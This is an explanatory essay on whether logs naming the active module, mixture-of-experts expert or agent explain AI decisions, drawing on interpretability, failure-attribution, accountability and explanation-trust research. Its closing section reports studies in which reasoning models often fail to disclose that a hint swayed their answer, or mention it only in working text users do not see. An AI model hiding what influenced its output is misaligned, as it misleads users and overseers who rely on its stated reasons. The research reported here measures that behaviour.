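Another experiment compared the experts that a model called Ling-mini used for pairs of related requests. While the model processed the requests, the experts were nearly identical within each pair. Once it began to write, they remained similar for some pairs but differed sharply for others, and nobody could have predicted which from the requests. A log that covers only the processing of a request therefore doesn't reliably show which experts the model used to write the answer.

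In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, processing a hard exam question activated nearly the same experts as processing an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. Removing 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers had little effect on how well the model predicted such texts, but a large effect when the texts included the model's answers. The researchers suspect that the late layers are already preparing the output, which gpt-oss-20b begins in much the same way whatever the topic. They saw no comparable overlap in ERNIE-4.5, which lacks gpt-oss-20b's reasoning format.

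### Being selected and having an effect

An expert can be in the selected set and still change almost nothing. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, warn that selection gives an expert only "the opportunity to process the token", because its output may be close to zero. They measure its contribution by multiplying its weight by the size of its output:

contribution = wₑ × ‖Eₑ(h)‖

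Suppose the router gives one expert a weight of 0.6 and another a weight of 0.1, but their outputs have sizes of 0.5 and 8. Their weighted contributions are 0.3 and 0.8, so the expert with the lower weight changed the hidden state more.

Even a large contribution may not affect the prediction, since other experts may contribute in the same direction or cancel it out. The direct test is to switch an expert off for one token and see whether the model's prediction changes. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) defines an expert's functional importance this way. The test resembles the swap test, except that no other module replaces the expert. *What Gets Activated* (2026) uses a gentler method, shifting an expert's routing score by one unit and comparing the model's output before and after.

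*Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) removed experts from the model Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and measured the change in prediction error. Some of the 50 experts with the highest router weights were making the predictions worse. The paper concludes that weights and usage counts show how much the router uses an expert, but not whether the expert helps.

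Together, though, the experts matter a great deal. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) set the output of every expert in a small model to zero, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 33.9 to 494.5. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) found that adding the experts the router ranks below its top choice improved prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, while the other 15 were inconclusive. They also found that different experts handle heavily overlapping regions of the space of hidden states, but that the experts the router chose fitted each token better than comparable alternatives in all 18 layers examined. So the choice of experts isn't arbitrary, but a log entry for one expert doesn't show that the expert mattered to the output.

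### Labels from an expert's strongest moments

Herbst and colleagues are the most optimistic about what experts do. They ran about 2 million tokens of varied text through three models and, for each expert, kept the 40 short passages in which its contribution peaked highest. A language model received 20 of these, along with the tokens the expert was making more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. Another language model received the label, 10 of the remaining passages, and 10 passages from other experts in the same layer, and judged which passages fitted the label.

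They labelled the experts in 14 layers this way, and most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, the combination of precision and recall that Subramanian and colleagues used for image modules. Some of the experts' roles are narrow. One expert helps complete chemical names, another supplies role-playing game vocabulary, and another responds to Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are fine-grained task specialists, which are narrower than a subject like biology but do more than react to particular tokens.

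To check the labels against the model's output, they took 30 experts from OLMoE, an open research model, and had a language model write 20 test sentences to suit each label. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert being tested should be active at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, that expert was among the eight that raised the probability of the target word most. When the sentences were written for other experts, the router didn't select the expert being tested in 80% of cases.

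That 80% is weaker evidence than it sounds. OLMoE activates only 8 of the 64 experts in a layer, so an expert with an average workload goes unselected for 87.5% of tokens anyway. Ranking in the top eight is also easy when only eight experts are active, since any selected expert that favours the target word does so. The useful evidence is the contrast with sentences that matched the experts' labels, for which the router consistently selected those experts. The researchers estimated each expert's influence from its direct effect on the output. They did not switch experts off, but they recommend doing so to test labels before relying on them.

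### An expert with several unrelated jobs

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that each expert must serve many fine-grained topics and patterns, because text contains far more of them than a layer has experts. Those assigned to one expert might be related, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery, or they might be unrelated.

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect a single expert to handle unrelated topics. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. And if training penalises uneven use of experts within small batches, the router has to spread the medical tokens in a mostly medical batch across all the experts.

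The researchers tested whether each expert has a single subject by using sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a hidden state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "words for injuries". For each expert, the researchers found the 20 features that best predicted its selection, then grouped features into about 50 clusters by the meaning of their descriptions. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 features would fall into one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6. The average was 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than random ones, but far from sharing a single subject.

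Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, an example chosen at random, is active for words about bruises and blisters, code and mathematical notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

Such a combination can still help predict what the router will do. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues gave a language model 45 features and asked for a prose description. Each feature came with examples where it was present, including some where the router selected the expert and some where it didn't. Another model then used the description to judge which of 100 new passages involved the expert (15 did). On gpt-oss-20b, these descriptions had an average F1 score of 0.49, compared with 0.30 for a list of the tokens most often routed to the expert. On OLMoE, the scores were 0.60 and 0.34.

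A score of 0.49 allows many errors. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, the descriptions picked out 64% of the passages that involved the expert, and 47% of the passages they picked were correct. Out of 100 passages, that means roughly 20 selected, of which about 10 are right, and 5 missed. A full set of descriptions for gpt-oss-20b would also be long, with 768 entries, one for each expert in each layer.

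### Why the results differ

The three studies asked different questions, as the table shows.

| | Wang and colleagues | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | When do two tokens or texts use the same experts? | What does an expert do when it contributes most? | When does the router select an expert? |
| Evidence | Hidden states and expert use across whole texts | The 40 strongest passages for each expert | Features that predict selection |
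| Test of descriptions | None | 10 matching passages and 10 others | 15 matching passages and 85 others |
| Models for the main results | Several, including gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5, Qwen3 | gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE |

The choice of model explains some of the disagreement. The collapse in late layers was most striking in gpt-oss-20b, whose experts Herbst and colleagues didn't label. Their best labels were for experts in Qwen3, which activates only 8 of 128, and they found that labels tend to be more reliable when the router selects a smaller share of the experts. Experts also differ by layer. In OLMoE, those in late layers promote much narrower sets of words than those in early layers.

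But Herbst and Lasy both studied OLMoE, including its last layer, so most of their disagreement must come from their methods. Lasy and colleagues confirmed this by scoring labels from Herbst's procedure on their own test. The labels averaged 0.305 for OLMoE, below the 0.342 for a plain list of tokens, and 19% scored zero because they were too narrow.

Part of the fall from above 0.8 occurs because half of Herbst's passages match the label, while only 15% of Lasy's do. Answering "active" every time would score 0.67 on Herbst's mix and 0.26 on Lasy's. A label that accepts 90% of matching passages and wrongly accepts 20% of the others would score 0.86 and 0.59. Lasy and colleagues also instructed their scoring model to reject loose matches, and they acknowledge that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

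The choice of passages probably matters more. An average OLMoE expert handles one token in eight, or about 250,000 of the 2 million that Herbst and colleagues processed. They used only its 40 strongest passages both to label the expert and to test the label. An expert could do one thing strongly and a dozen other things weakly, and this procedure would describe only the strong one.

The studies also differ in what they measure, since Lasy and colleagues describe an expert's inputs and Herbst and colleagues mostly describe its outputs. An expert that closes brackets is useful in algebra, code and legal citations, so someone studying its inputs might count three or four unrelated topics, while someone studying its outputs would find one job. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by meaning or by the processing they need. If experts group them by processing, the two findings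 are partly compatible. This can't be assumed for every expert, though, because it would be hard to find one operation that bruises and diodes both need.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examines the dispute at the level of individual neurons, within and across experts. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and 128 routed experts per layer, by disabling experts in a preregistered experiment. According to its full title, the apparent modularity "mostly dissolves", which counts against assuming that neat labels from small models will apply to large ones.

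### Designs meant to be readable

One response is to build models whose experts are easier to interpret. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), Ternovtsii and Bilak give each expert an "anchor", a list of numbers of the same kind as a hidden state. The router scores each expert by the angle between its anchor and the token's hidden state, so anyone can check which anchors the token was closest to. In a matched comparison, a standard router predicted slightly better and its experts specialised about as well. Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute the specialisation to how they trained the models and don't claim to explain what happens inside an expert.

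The new router is also only modestly easier to interpret. A standard router already compares the hidden state with one row of weights per expert, and the new one mainly removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Someone who knows that a token was close to anchor 17 still has to find out what anchor 17 represents.

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), Ternovtsii and Bilak simplify the experts themselves. Each expert responds to a single direction in the hidden state and adds to a single direction, so a researcher can list the words its output makes more likely. One promotes "before", "after" and "prior", and another promotes European capitals. Ternovtsii and Bilak call them monosemantic, or single-meaning, "by construction". Yet when they inspected all 8,192 experts, they judged only about 15% to be clear specialists and 65% to be moderately mixed.

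The design does offer good evidence about how experts affect the output. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", disabling one expert cut the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%. Blocking an expert for words about time lowered the probability of such words by 33.7%, while blocking a randomly chosen expert had no effect. Blocking the experts labelled for numbers and for connecting words had almost no effect either, because the router rarely selected them for the test prompts. The results show that some experts can have checkable functions, but these models have at most 84 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of gpt-oss-20b, so the results don't show that experts in a large commercial model do.

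### What "expert 17 was active" tells a reader

Suppose the log for an answer about a loan contains the entry "layer 15, expert 17". OLMoE has an expert at that position, which closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. The expert's label had a perfect score of 1.0, among the best in the study by Herbst and colleagues.

If the entry covers the whole answer, it provides almost no information. An expert with an average workload would be active for about 60 of 500 tokens, so it would be surprising if the expert were never active.

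If the entry is for one token, a reader who accepts the specialist view would usually be wrong to infer that the model was closing a bracket. Herbst and colleagues found that the router sends this expert all kinds of tokens. On their scale from 0, for an expert whose tokens are typical of its layer, to 1, it never scores above 0.065 for the tokens it receives, but reaches 0.349 for the tokens it promotes. The label describes what the expert does when its contribution is large, so the reader would also need to know the size of the contribution. The entry could then explain a closing bracket rather well, but not why the answer advised against the loan.

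If Lasy and colleagues are right, a log entry naming an active expert means that the token probably matched at least one item on a list of unrelated patterns. The reader needs that list and must then check the text to see which item applies. For expert 2 in gpt-oss-20b, the word "bruised" would identify the item, but the reader would then have learned more from the word than from the log.

If Wang and colleagues are right, the entry means only that the token's hidden state scored highly against row 17 of the router's table. Tokens with similar hidden states would have gone to the same expert, and some with very different hidden states might have too. To say what the tokens with similar hidden states have in common, researchers would need to understand the hidden states themselves, which they can't yet do even for models without experts.

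## What people can do with a module report

An entry such as "expert 17 was active" may be worth recording even if it explains very little about an answer. A fire panel that shows an alarm on the third floor doesn't explain the fire, but firefighters can use it to decide where to go. The value of a module report likewise depends on who receives it and what they can do with it.

In *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) adopts Metcalf and colleagues' account of accountability, in which someone provides information about a system, a forum evaluates it, and changes or other consequences follow. An engineer, a rejected applicant and a court can all ask about a decision, but they have very different means of getting answers.

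### The engineer looking for a fault

A module report is most useful to an engineer because she can investigate much of what it leaves out. If a lender's refusals double overnight and the log shows that module B produced nearly all the extra ones, she can inspect module B, rerun it on yesterday's applications, or replace it with module A.

*Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023) proposes explaining the failures of complex machines part by part. Each subsystem would state the reasons and dependencies behind its behaviour in a shared symbolic language. The subsystems would use these explanations to defend their behaviour to each other, and the machine would combine them into one mostly causal account for a person to read. Gilpin has applied earlier versions of the idea to self-driving cars. After a crash, an investigator might learn that the camera system had reported a plastic bag, that the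 radar had reported a solid object, and that the braking system had relied on the camera.

A module report would supply only the names of the subsystems in that account. Gilpin's proposal adds a reason from each subsystem and lets people correct or withdraw an explanation that turns out to be wrong. Reliable reasons are hard to get from subsystems that are neural networks, because a learned module may not do what its name suggests, and a reason attached to it could be just as misleading as the name. Gilpin lists combining neural and symbolic reasoning as ongoing work.

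Researchers have measured how much knowing which component acted helps an investigator when several language-model agents work together. One agent might browse the web and another read files, while an orchestrator assigns the tasks. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 such systems. Exactly one agent acts at each step and the log records which one, so an investigator has a module report for every step.

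Those reports did not settle which agent was responsible. Three experts spent about 84 hours between them deciding which agent had caused each failure and at which step, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They were looking for what Zhang and colleagues call the decisive error. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An action by agent *i* at step *t* of a run τ is a decisive error if

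Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

where τ′ is the same run with that one action corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from it. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts. This is close to the swap test, except that the investigator replaces a single action with a correct one instead of replacing the whole module.

Zhang and colleagues then gave language models the experts' task. A model that read the whole log at once named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Reading the log one step at a time worked better for finding the right step, but succeeded in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for random guessing. Researchers have since improved on both figures (*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* and *ASCon*, both 2026), but finding the step remains harder than finding the agent.

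| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Best methods in Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Best combination in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Trained model in *ASCon* (2026), on a different set of failures | 81.6% | 63.9% |

A judge can name the right agent without finding the mistake. When *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) repeated the test on the harder part of Who&When, a model that read the whole log named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%. The paper concludes that "a judge often blames the right agent for the wrong reason".

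Still, naming the agent helps find the step. Zhang and colleagues had a model first pick the agent from the whole log, then look for the mistake only among that agent's steps. The model found the right step in 12.3% of cases, up from 7.9%, even though it picked the wrong agent in 43%. The total errors assigned to each agent were also more reliable than the individual verdicts. For the one hand-built system in the dataset, all three methods agreed with the experts that the web-browsing agent had made the most decisive errors. That result can help an engineer decide which component to improve first, but it can't help someone find out what went wrong in her own case.

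### Failures with no single culprit

These scores all measure agreement with labels, and the labels in Who&When record what people thought would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell from a finished log whether an event caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They want researchers to restore the system to the moment of the event, change one thing, and run it again.

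Newer datasets have moved in that direction. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers created the 12,326 failures in Who&When Pro by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping only the cases where the error made the run fail, so the responsible agent is known from the start. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) provides 220 failed runs with complete execution traces, from systems that an investigator can still run.

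Many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied an agent that handled requests from simulated airline and retail customers. For each failure, they looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still possible, and the point where it stopped was labeled the decisive step by convention.

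As a result, a rule that always blames the last step, without reading anything, agreed with the labels 67% to 96% of the time on their data. The rule did little better than chance on the failures that replay could confirm. An incident team that always blamed the last component to act could therefore agree with the labels very often and still learn almost nothing.

Replaying a decision requires more than a log of which modules ran. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from the middle of runs in a test environment where tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the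 original. The test used no language model, and the differences never changed the final grade, so it is unclear how much they would matter in practice. Still, an engineer who reruns a refusal and gets an approval should check that she has rerun the same case before she blames the module.

### The person affected

A rejected applicant can sometimes use a module report to check whether she got what she asked for, though she can't open module B, rerun it or compare it with module A. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system in ChatGPT that could send a message on a sensitive or emotional subject to a different model from the one the user had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the chatbot would tell users which model was active if they asked. A user who had chosen a model for its manner could then find out that another had answered, and complain or switch to another service.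 She would not learn what in her message had caused the switch, or why the other model answered as it did.

Most people who receive a decision haven't chosen a module, so they have nothing to check the report against. The worry is that the report will satisfy them anyway, as "because I have to make copies" satisfied people who were asked to let someone use a photocopier first. But *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), which first reported that experiment, is less alarming than its reputation.

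Each of the 120 people at a New York university heard the bare request, the request with the empty reason, or the request with a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the person being asked, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
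| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but for large favours it worked no better than giving no reason. Langer and colleagues had predicted this, because they expected people to pay attention to a reason's content once agreeing required some effort. A refused loan or permit matters far more to a person than a wait at the copier, so their theory suggests that she would notice that "module B handled it" gives no reason.

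Even the result for small favours is shaky. The groups had only 15 or 16 people each, and a reanalysis, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), puts the standard error at about 14 points for the 33-point rise and about 19 for the contrast between small and large favours. Folkes ran four related studies, published as *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), and the two that repeated requests from the original experiment did not reproduce its result. In another, people were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who felt sick, so they were evidently listening. Langer's team replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

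Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to software. They asked 30 people to plan meals with a diet app for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. One group got no explanations, one got real ones, and one got empty ones, such as a statement that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Such an explanation is very nearly a module report, since it names only the component that produced the recommendation.

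In a study by Eiband and colleagues, an app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four of the ten people given empty explanations did, as did four of the ten given real ones. The two groups given explanations reported similar levels of trust, generally higher than in the group without them. All the participants had a background in information technology, the groups were tiny, and little was at stake, so the researchers treat the result as a reason for larger studies.

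*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) also tested whether people could use what they had been told. In the study, 189 people practised choosing the best age for someone to start drawing a US state pension, then took a test without help. An empty explanation might read "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." A useful one would add that the person was likely to live long, so waiting for higher monthly payments would pay off.

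In the test, people who had received useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for those given empty explanations and 2.87 for those given none. The last two groups performed equally well by the researchers' statistical test, so the empty explanations had taught people nothing. Yet people were as satisfied with the program that gave empty explanations as with the one that gave useful ones. A lender could therefore get good ratings from applicants for notices that don't help them.

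Other experiments have found that explanations don't always increase trust and can even reduce it. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised people's reported trust, and they lowered it for the most accurate system. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with an AI's help, whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none. Shymanski and colleagues also describe a study by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations increased trust only when people thought the explanations came from a human. The evidence that empty explanations leave people no better informed is therefore stronger than the evidence that they increase trust.

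No published experiment seems to have tested module reports themselves. The nearest is probably *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), which studied how well 124 non-experts understood an agent playing a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influenced the agent. Another saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected from each action. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. Both displays show something about the agent's particular situation, which a module's name doesn't, so it would be surprising if the name alone did better. Researchers could easily test this directly by showing people the Pac-Man agent with and without the name of the active policy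 and asking them to predict its next turn.

### The reviewer who depends on the organisation's labels

A court or regulator can do much more with a module report than an applicant can, because it can demand documents, hear experts and compare thousands of cases. But the organisation under review decides what counts as a module and what to call it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that organisations making decisions about people often effectively act on the public's behalf, but may use secrecy to serve themselves. They focus mainly on firms that withhold information by citing trade secrets or the risk that people will game the system. A firm could get much the same benefit by disclosing a true report about badly chosen modules.

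Suppose a lender's software uses one set of weights for salaried applicants and another for self-employed ones, and wrongly refuses 4 of 200 salaried applicants and 40 of 200 self-employed ones. If the lender calls each set of weights a module, a reviewer who sorts the errors by module will find rates of 2% and 20% and ask what is wrong with the second module. If the lender calls the whole system one module, "credit assessment", she will find a single error rate of 11%. Both reports describe the same software accurately. The lender could also report hundreds of tiny modules by number, as in a log of a language model's experts.

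The lender also chooses the module's name, which affects how much the report reveals. A module that lowers the scores of people from certain postcodes could appear in the log as "postcode adjustment", "regional risk" or "model 4", and only the first would give a reader an obvious reason to ask about postcodes. An unclear name need not be an attempt to mislead, because engineers usually divide software so that it is easy to build and maintain, and they choose names for other engineers to use.

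Cofone and Strandburg suggest that organisations disclose their error rates, including how these differ between social groups, because this reveals little that a competitor or a cheat could use. Strong disparities would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation could try to rebut. If the reviewer in the example can compare error rates for salaried and self-employed applicants, she will find the problem however the lender has divided its software. She can then use the module log, which may show where in the system the errors arise.

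A module report can also lead people to blame a component when the people who built or deployed it are responsible. "The fraud module malfunctioned, and we have replaced it" sounds like an admission of responsibility, but it doesn't identify who trained the module on old files from one district, who set its threshold, or who decided that nobody needed to check its refusals. The methods for finding faults among agents have the same limitation. They can only identify an agent and a step, so they can't attribute a failure to the managers who launched the system without testing it.

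Faults often lie outside any one component. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 runs by teams of agents, in which poor coordination and flaws in system design did as much harm as individual model errors. A component can also fail because of earlier work it builds on. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents had to fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers restored the software to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when they had to build on earlier repairs. A log would show which agent was active when a later repair failed, although the cause might be a repair made hours before.

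This kind of blame is especially convenient for an organisation that investigates itself. O'Shaughnessy warns that accountability suffers when a developer supplies the information, judges it and decides how to respond, since no outsider can force a change. Explanations can also shift the work of getting redress onto individuals. If a lender sends every applicant the name of the module that acted, each applicant sees only her own case, so none can see that the same module keeps refusing self-employed people.

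The best defense of module reports is that they are hard to fake, since the system records them at the time of the decision. Engineers can make them even harder to fake by adding to each log entry a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so that altering one entry breaks the chain of fingerprints after it. If the lender also deposits the latest fingerprint with an outside body every night, it can't rewrite last month's log without being detected.

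A log of which modules acted can fully answer some of a reviewer's questions, particularly about procedure. If a bank has promised that its identity check runs before every refusal, an auditor can count the refusals for which it didn't run. She can also find out whether the bank sent applicants from one branch to a stricter module, or kept using a module after announcing its withdrawal. These are serious problems that a written statement of reasons might never reveal.

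But the fingerprints protect only what the lender chose to record. They would preserve the label "regional risk" unchanged, or a log that treated the whole system as one module. To find out why the software refused a particular person, the auditor would have to rerun the application, which she could do only if the lender had also kept the application, the version of each module that handled it, and any random numbers the system had used.

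## What must be added to make a module report a statement of reasons

A lender that keeps enough records to rerun a refusal can find out most of what a module report leaves out. To turn the report into a statement of reasons, it has to add five things:

1. The router's rule and the inputs that triggered it. An engineer can read these from the router's code or, if the router is learned, change the inputs one at a time and see where the case goes.
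2. The considerations inside the module. Engineers can split the module's score into parts, or build the module in a readable form from the start.
3. What would have changed the outcome. The lender alters the application and reruns the whole system.
4. The priority between the system's aims, and who set it. This comes from people and their files.
5. Evidence that the module does what its label suggests. This comes from tests like those on image modules and small agents.

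Most of the technical work concerns the considerations inside the module, which are the hardest to supply when the module is a neural network.

### Splitting a module's score by type of reward

Designers of a learning agent often build its reward from several meaningful parts, such as fuel costs and crash penalties, and then add them up before the agent learns anything. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the parts separate. For each type of reward *c*, the agent learns how much of that type to expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. The overall value of the action is the sum over all types:

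Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total. To explain why it preferred action a₁ to action a₂, we subtract one from the other type by type:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference counts in favour of a₁, and a negative one counts against it.

The Pac-Man agent's constraint policy would suit this method because its rewards cover four kinds of event. The table uses invented numbers for two positions where the policy turns west but could have turned east.

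| Type of reward | West minus east, with a scared ghost close by to the east | West minus east, with no ghost close by |
|---|---|---|
| Eating dots | −12 | +9 |
| Winning | +5 | +6 |
| Eating ghosts | +270 | −4 |
| Losing | −3 | −8 |
| Total | +260 | +3 |

The module report is "constraint policy" for both of Pac-Man's turns west, but the reasons differ. When the ghost was nearby, he turned west to avoid eating it. When no ghost was nearby, he turned west for the dots and a better chance of winning, although the risk of eating a ghost later counted slightly against the move.

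Some agents have more than ten types of reward, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a shorter explanation, the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. With the ghost nearby, the disadvantages add up to 15, and sparing the ghost is enough to outweigh them. In the other position, the disadvantages add up to 12 and the advantage from the dots is only 9, so the explanation must also include winning.

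The parts of an action's score are informative only if they reflect what the agent will do next. An older method trained each part as though it alone would control the agent from then on. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stood directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the gold part of its score included gold bars that it never went on to collect. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action with the highest total score and update every part on the assumption that the agent will take that action. They proved that the parts then converge to the correct values, at least in problems small enough for the agent to store a separate value for every situation and action.

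They also used the method on an agent that lands a spacecraft. Near the landing pad, the agent's choices depended almost entirely on its speed and its distance from the pad, for which the designers had added extra rewards to help it learn. The researchers had expected the penalty for crashing to matter most. A module called "crash avoidance" could also depend almost entirely on speed and distance, and nobody would know from its name.

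A score of +270 for ghosts still doesn't identify the ghost or where it was, so the explanation also needs the facts of the situation. This fits the strategy-game experiment, where only people who saw both kinds of information understood the agent significantly better.

A further problem is that a list of considerations can't replace a test of what would have changed the outcome. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) illustrates this with a credit-scoring procedure proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo. The procedure takes the difference between an applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference profile, and divides it among factors such as missed payments. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit limits add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and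 recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally between the two interacting factors, so each gets 2, and a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the enquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit limits wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

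### Policies that people can read

Engineers don't have to take a module apart if they build it as a decision tree or a short program. A tree applies a series of tests to each case, such as whether debts exceed 40% of income and whether savings would cover three months of payments. The path through the tree records which tests produced the refusal. The path doesn't explain why the limit is 40%, and a tree with thousands of tests is too large to read in practice.

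If the module is already opaque, researchers can build a readable approximation from its behaviour. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) describe each situation in a few plain terms, count which actions the agent takes in each, and test guesses about what the agent is trying to achieve. They point out that reliability and readability tend to conflict, because the most reliable explanation of a complex model would be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the most readable might be a misleading simplification. A lender that uses an approximation therefore has to check it against the original module.

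The nurse-scheduling program of Merhout and Inclezan works from explicit rules, so it can explain a choice by identifying the violation that the choice avoided. In one example, a user asks why a nurse, Howard, didn't get the day shift on 8 February 2024. The program adds a requirement that he get that shift, runs the scheduler again, and looks for new penalties. It then reports that Yanni, who prefers days, would have had to work that night.

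This answer contains both a consideration and a counterfactual, but it is less exact than it looks because the scheduler couldn't find the best alternative in a reasonable time. The program stopped it after five seconds and used the latest schedule it had produced. The program warns that another schedule might have disappointed someone else. Of 12 people surveyed, five wanted more information than this explanation gave, while only three wanted more from a simpler one about a nurse's preferred day off.

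The program is also a good example of a stated priority. Merhout and Inclezan set a higher penalty for understaffing than for splitting a nurse's days off because split days off threaten the hospital's work less. Once the penalties are public, other people can work out their consequences. Leaving a shift one nurse short adds 6 penalty points and ignoring three nurses' preferences adds 9, so a scheduler that minimises the total would leave the shift short rather than ignore the preferences. A ward manager might well dispute that choice.

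Any system with competing aims needs a decision like this. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, give the example of an agent that must tidy a room efficiently without damaging anything delicate. Someone has to set the rate at which the agent trades damage against speed, and an engineer who inspects the finished agent may find that rate but not the reason for it. The same is true of λ in the Pac-Man agent.

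Other designers build reasons into the agent itself. In 2024, Baum and colleagues proposed an agent with a filter that limits its learned policy to actions that conform to the moral reasons the agent recognises. A human judge can improve the filter by giving feedback on particular cases. When the filter blocks an action, the reason it used is also the explanation. But if several actions pass the filter, the learned policy chooses among them, and that choice still needs explaining.

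### Letting a language model write the reasons

A lender could also ask a language model to write the reasons, especially if a language model made the decision. The reasons would be fluent, but they might not accurately describe how the decision was made. Researchers usually test for this by adding something to a question to influence the model's answer and checking whether the model discloses that influence.

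Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added remarks such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to exam questions. When a remark changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning described that effect. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, described the effect in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for a similar model without that training. Disclosure also depended on the kind of influence, and every model's rate was close to zero when a user replied "Are you sure?"

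In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures are approximate because three ways of scoring the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

Many of these disclosures never reach the user. Reasoning models produce a long working text and then a separate answer, and the user may see only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint and searched both texts for words related to that hint.

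| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Working text and answer | 32.4% |
| Working text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

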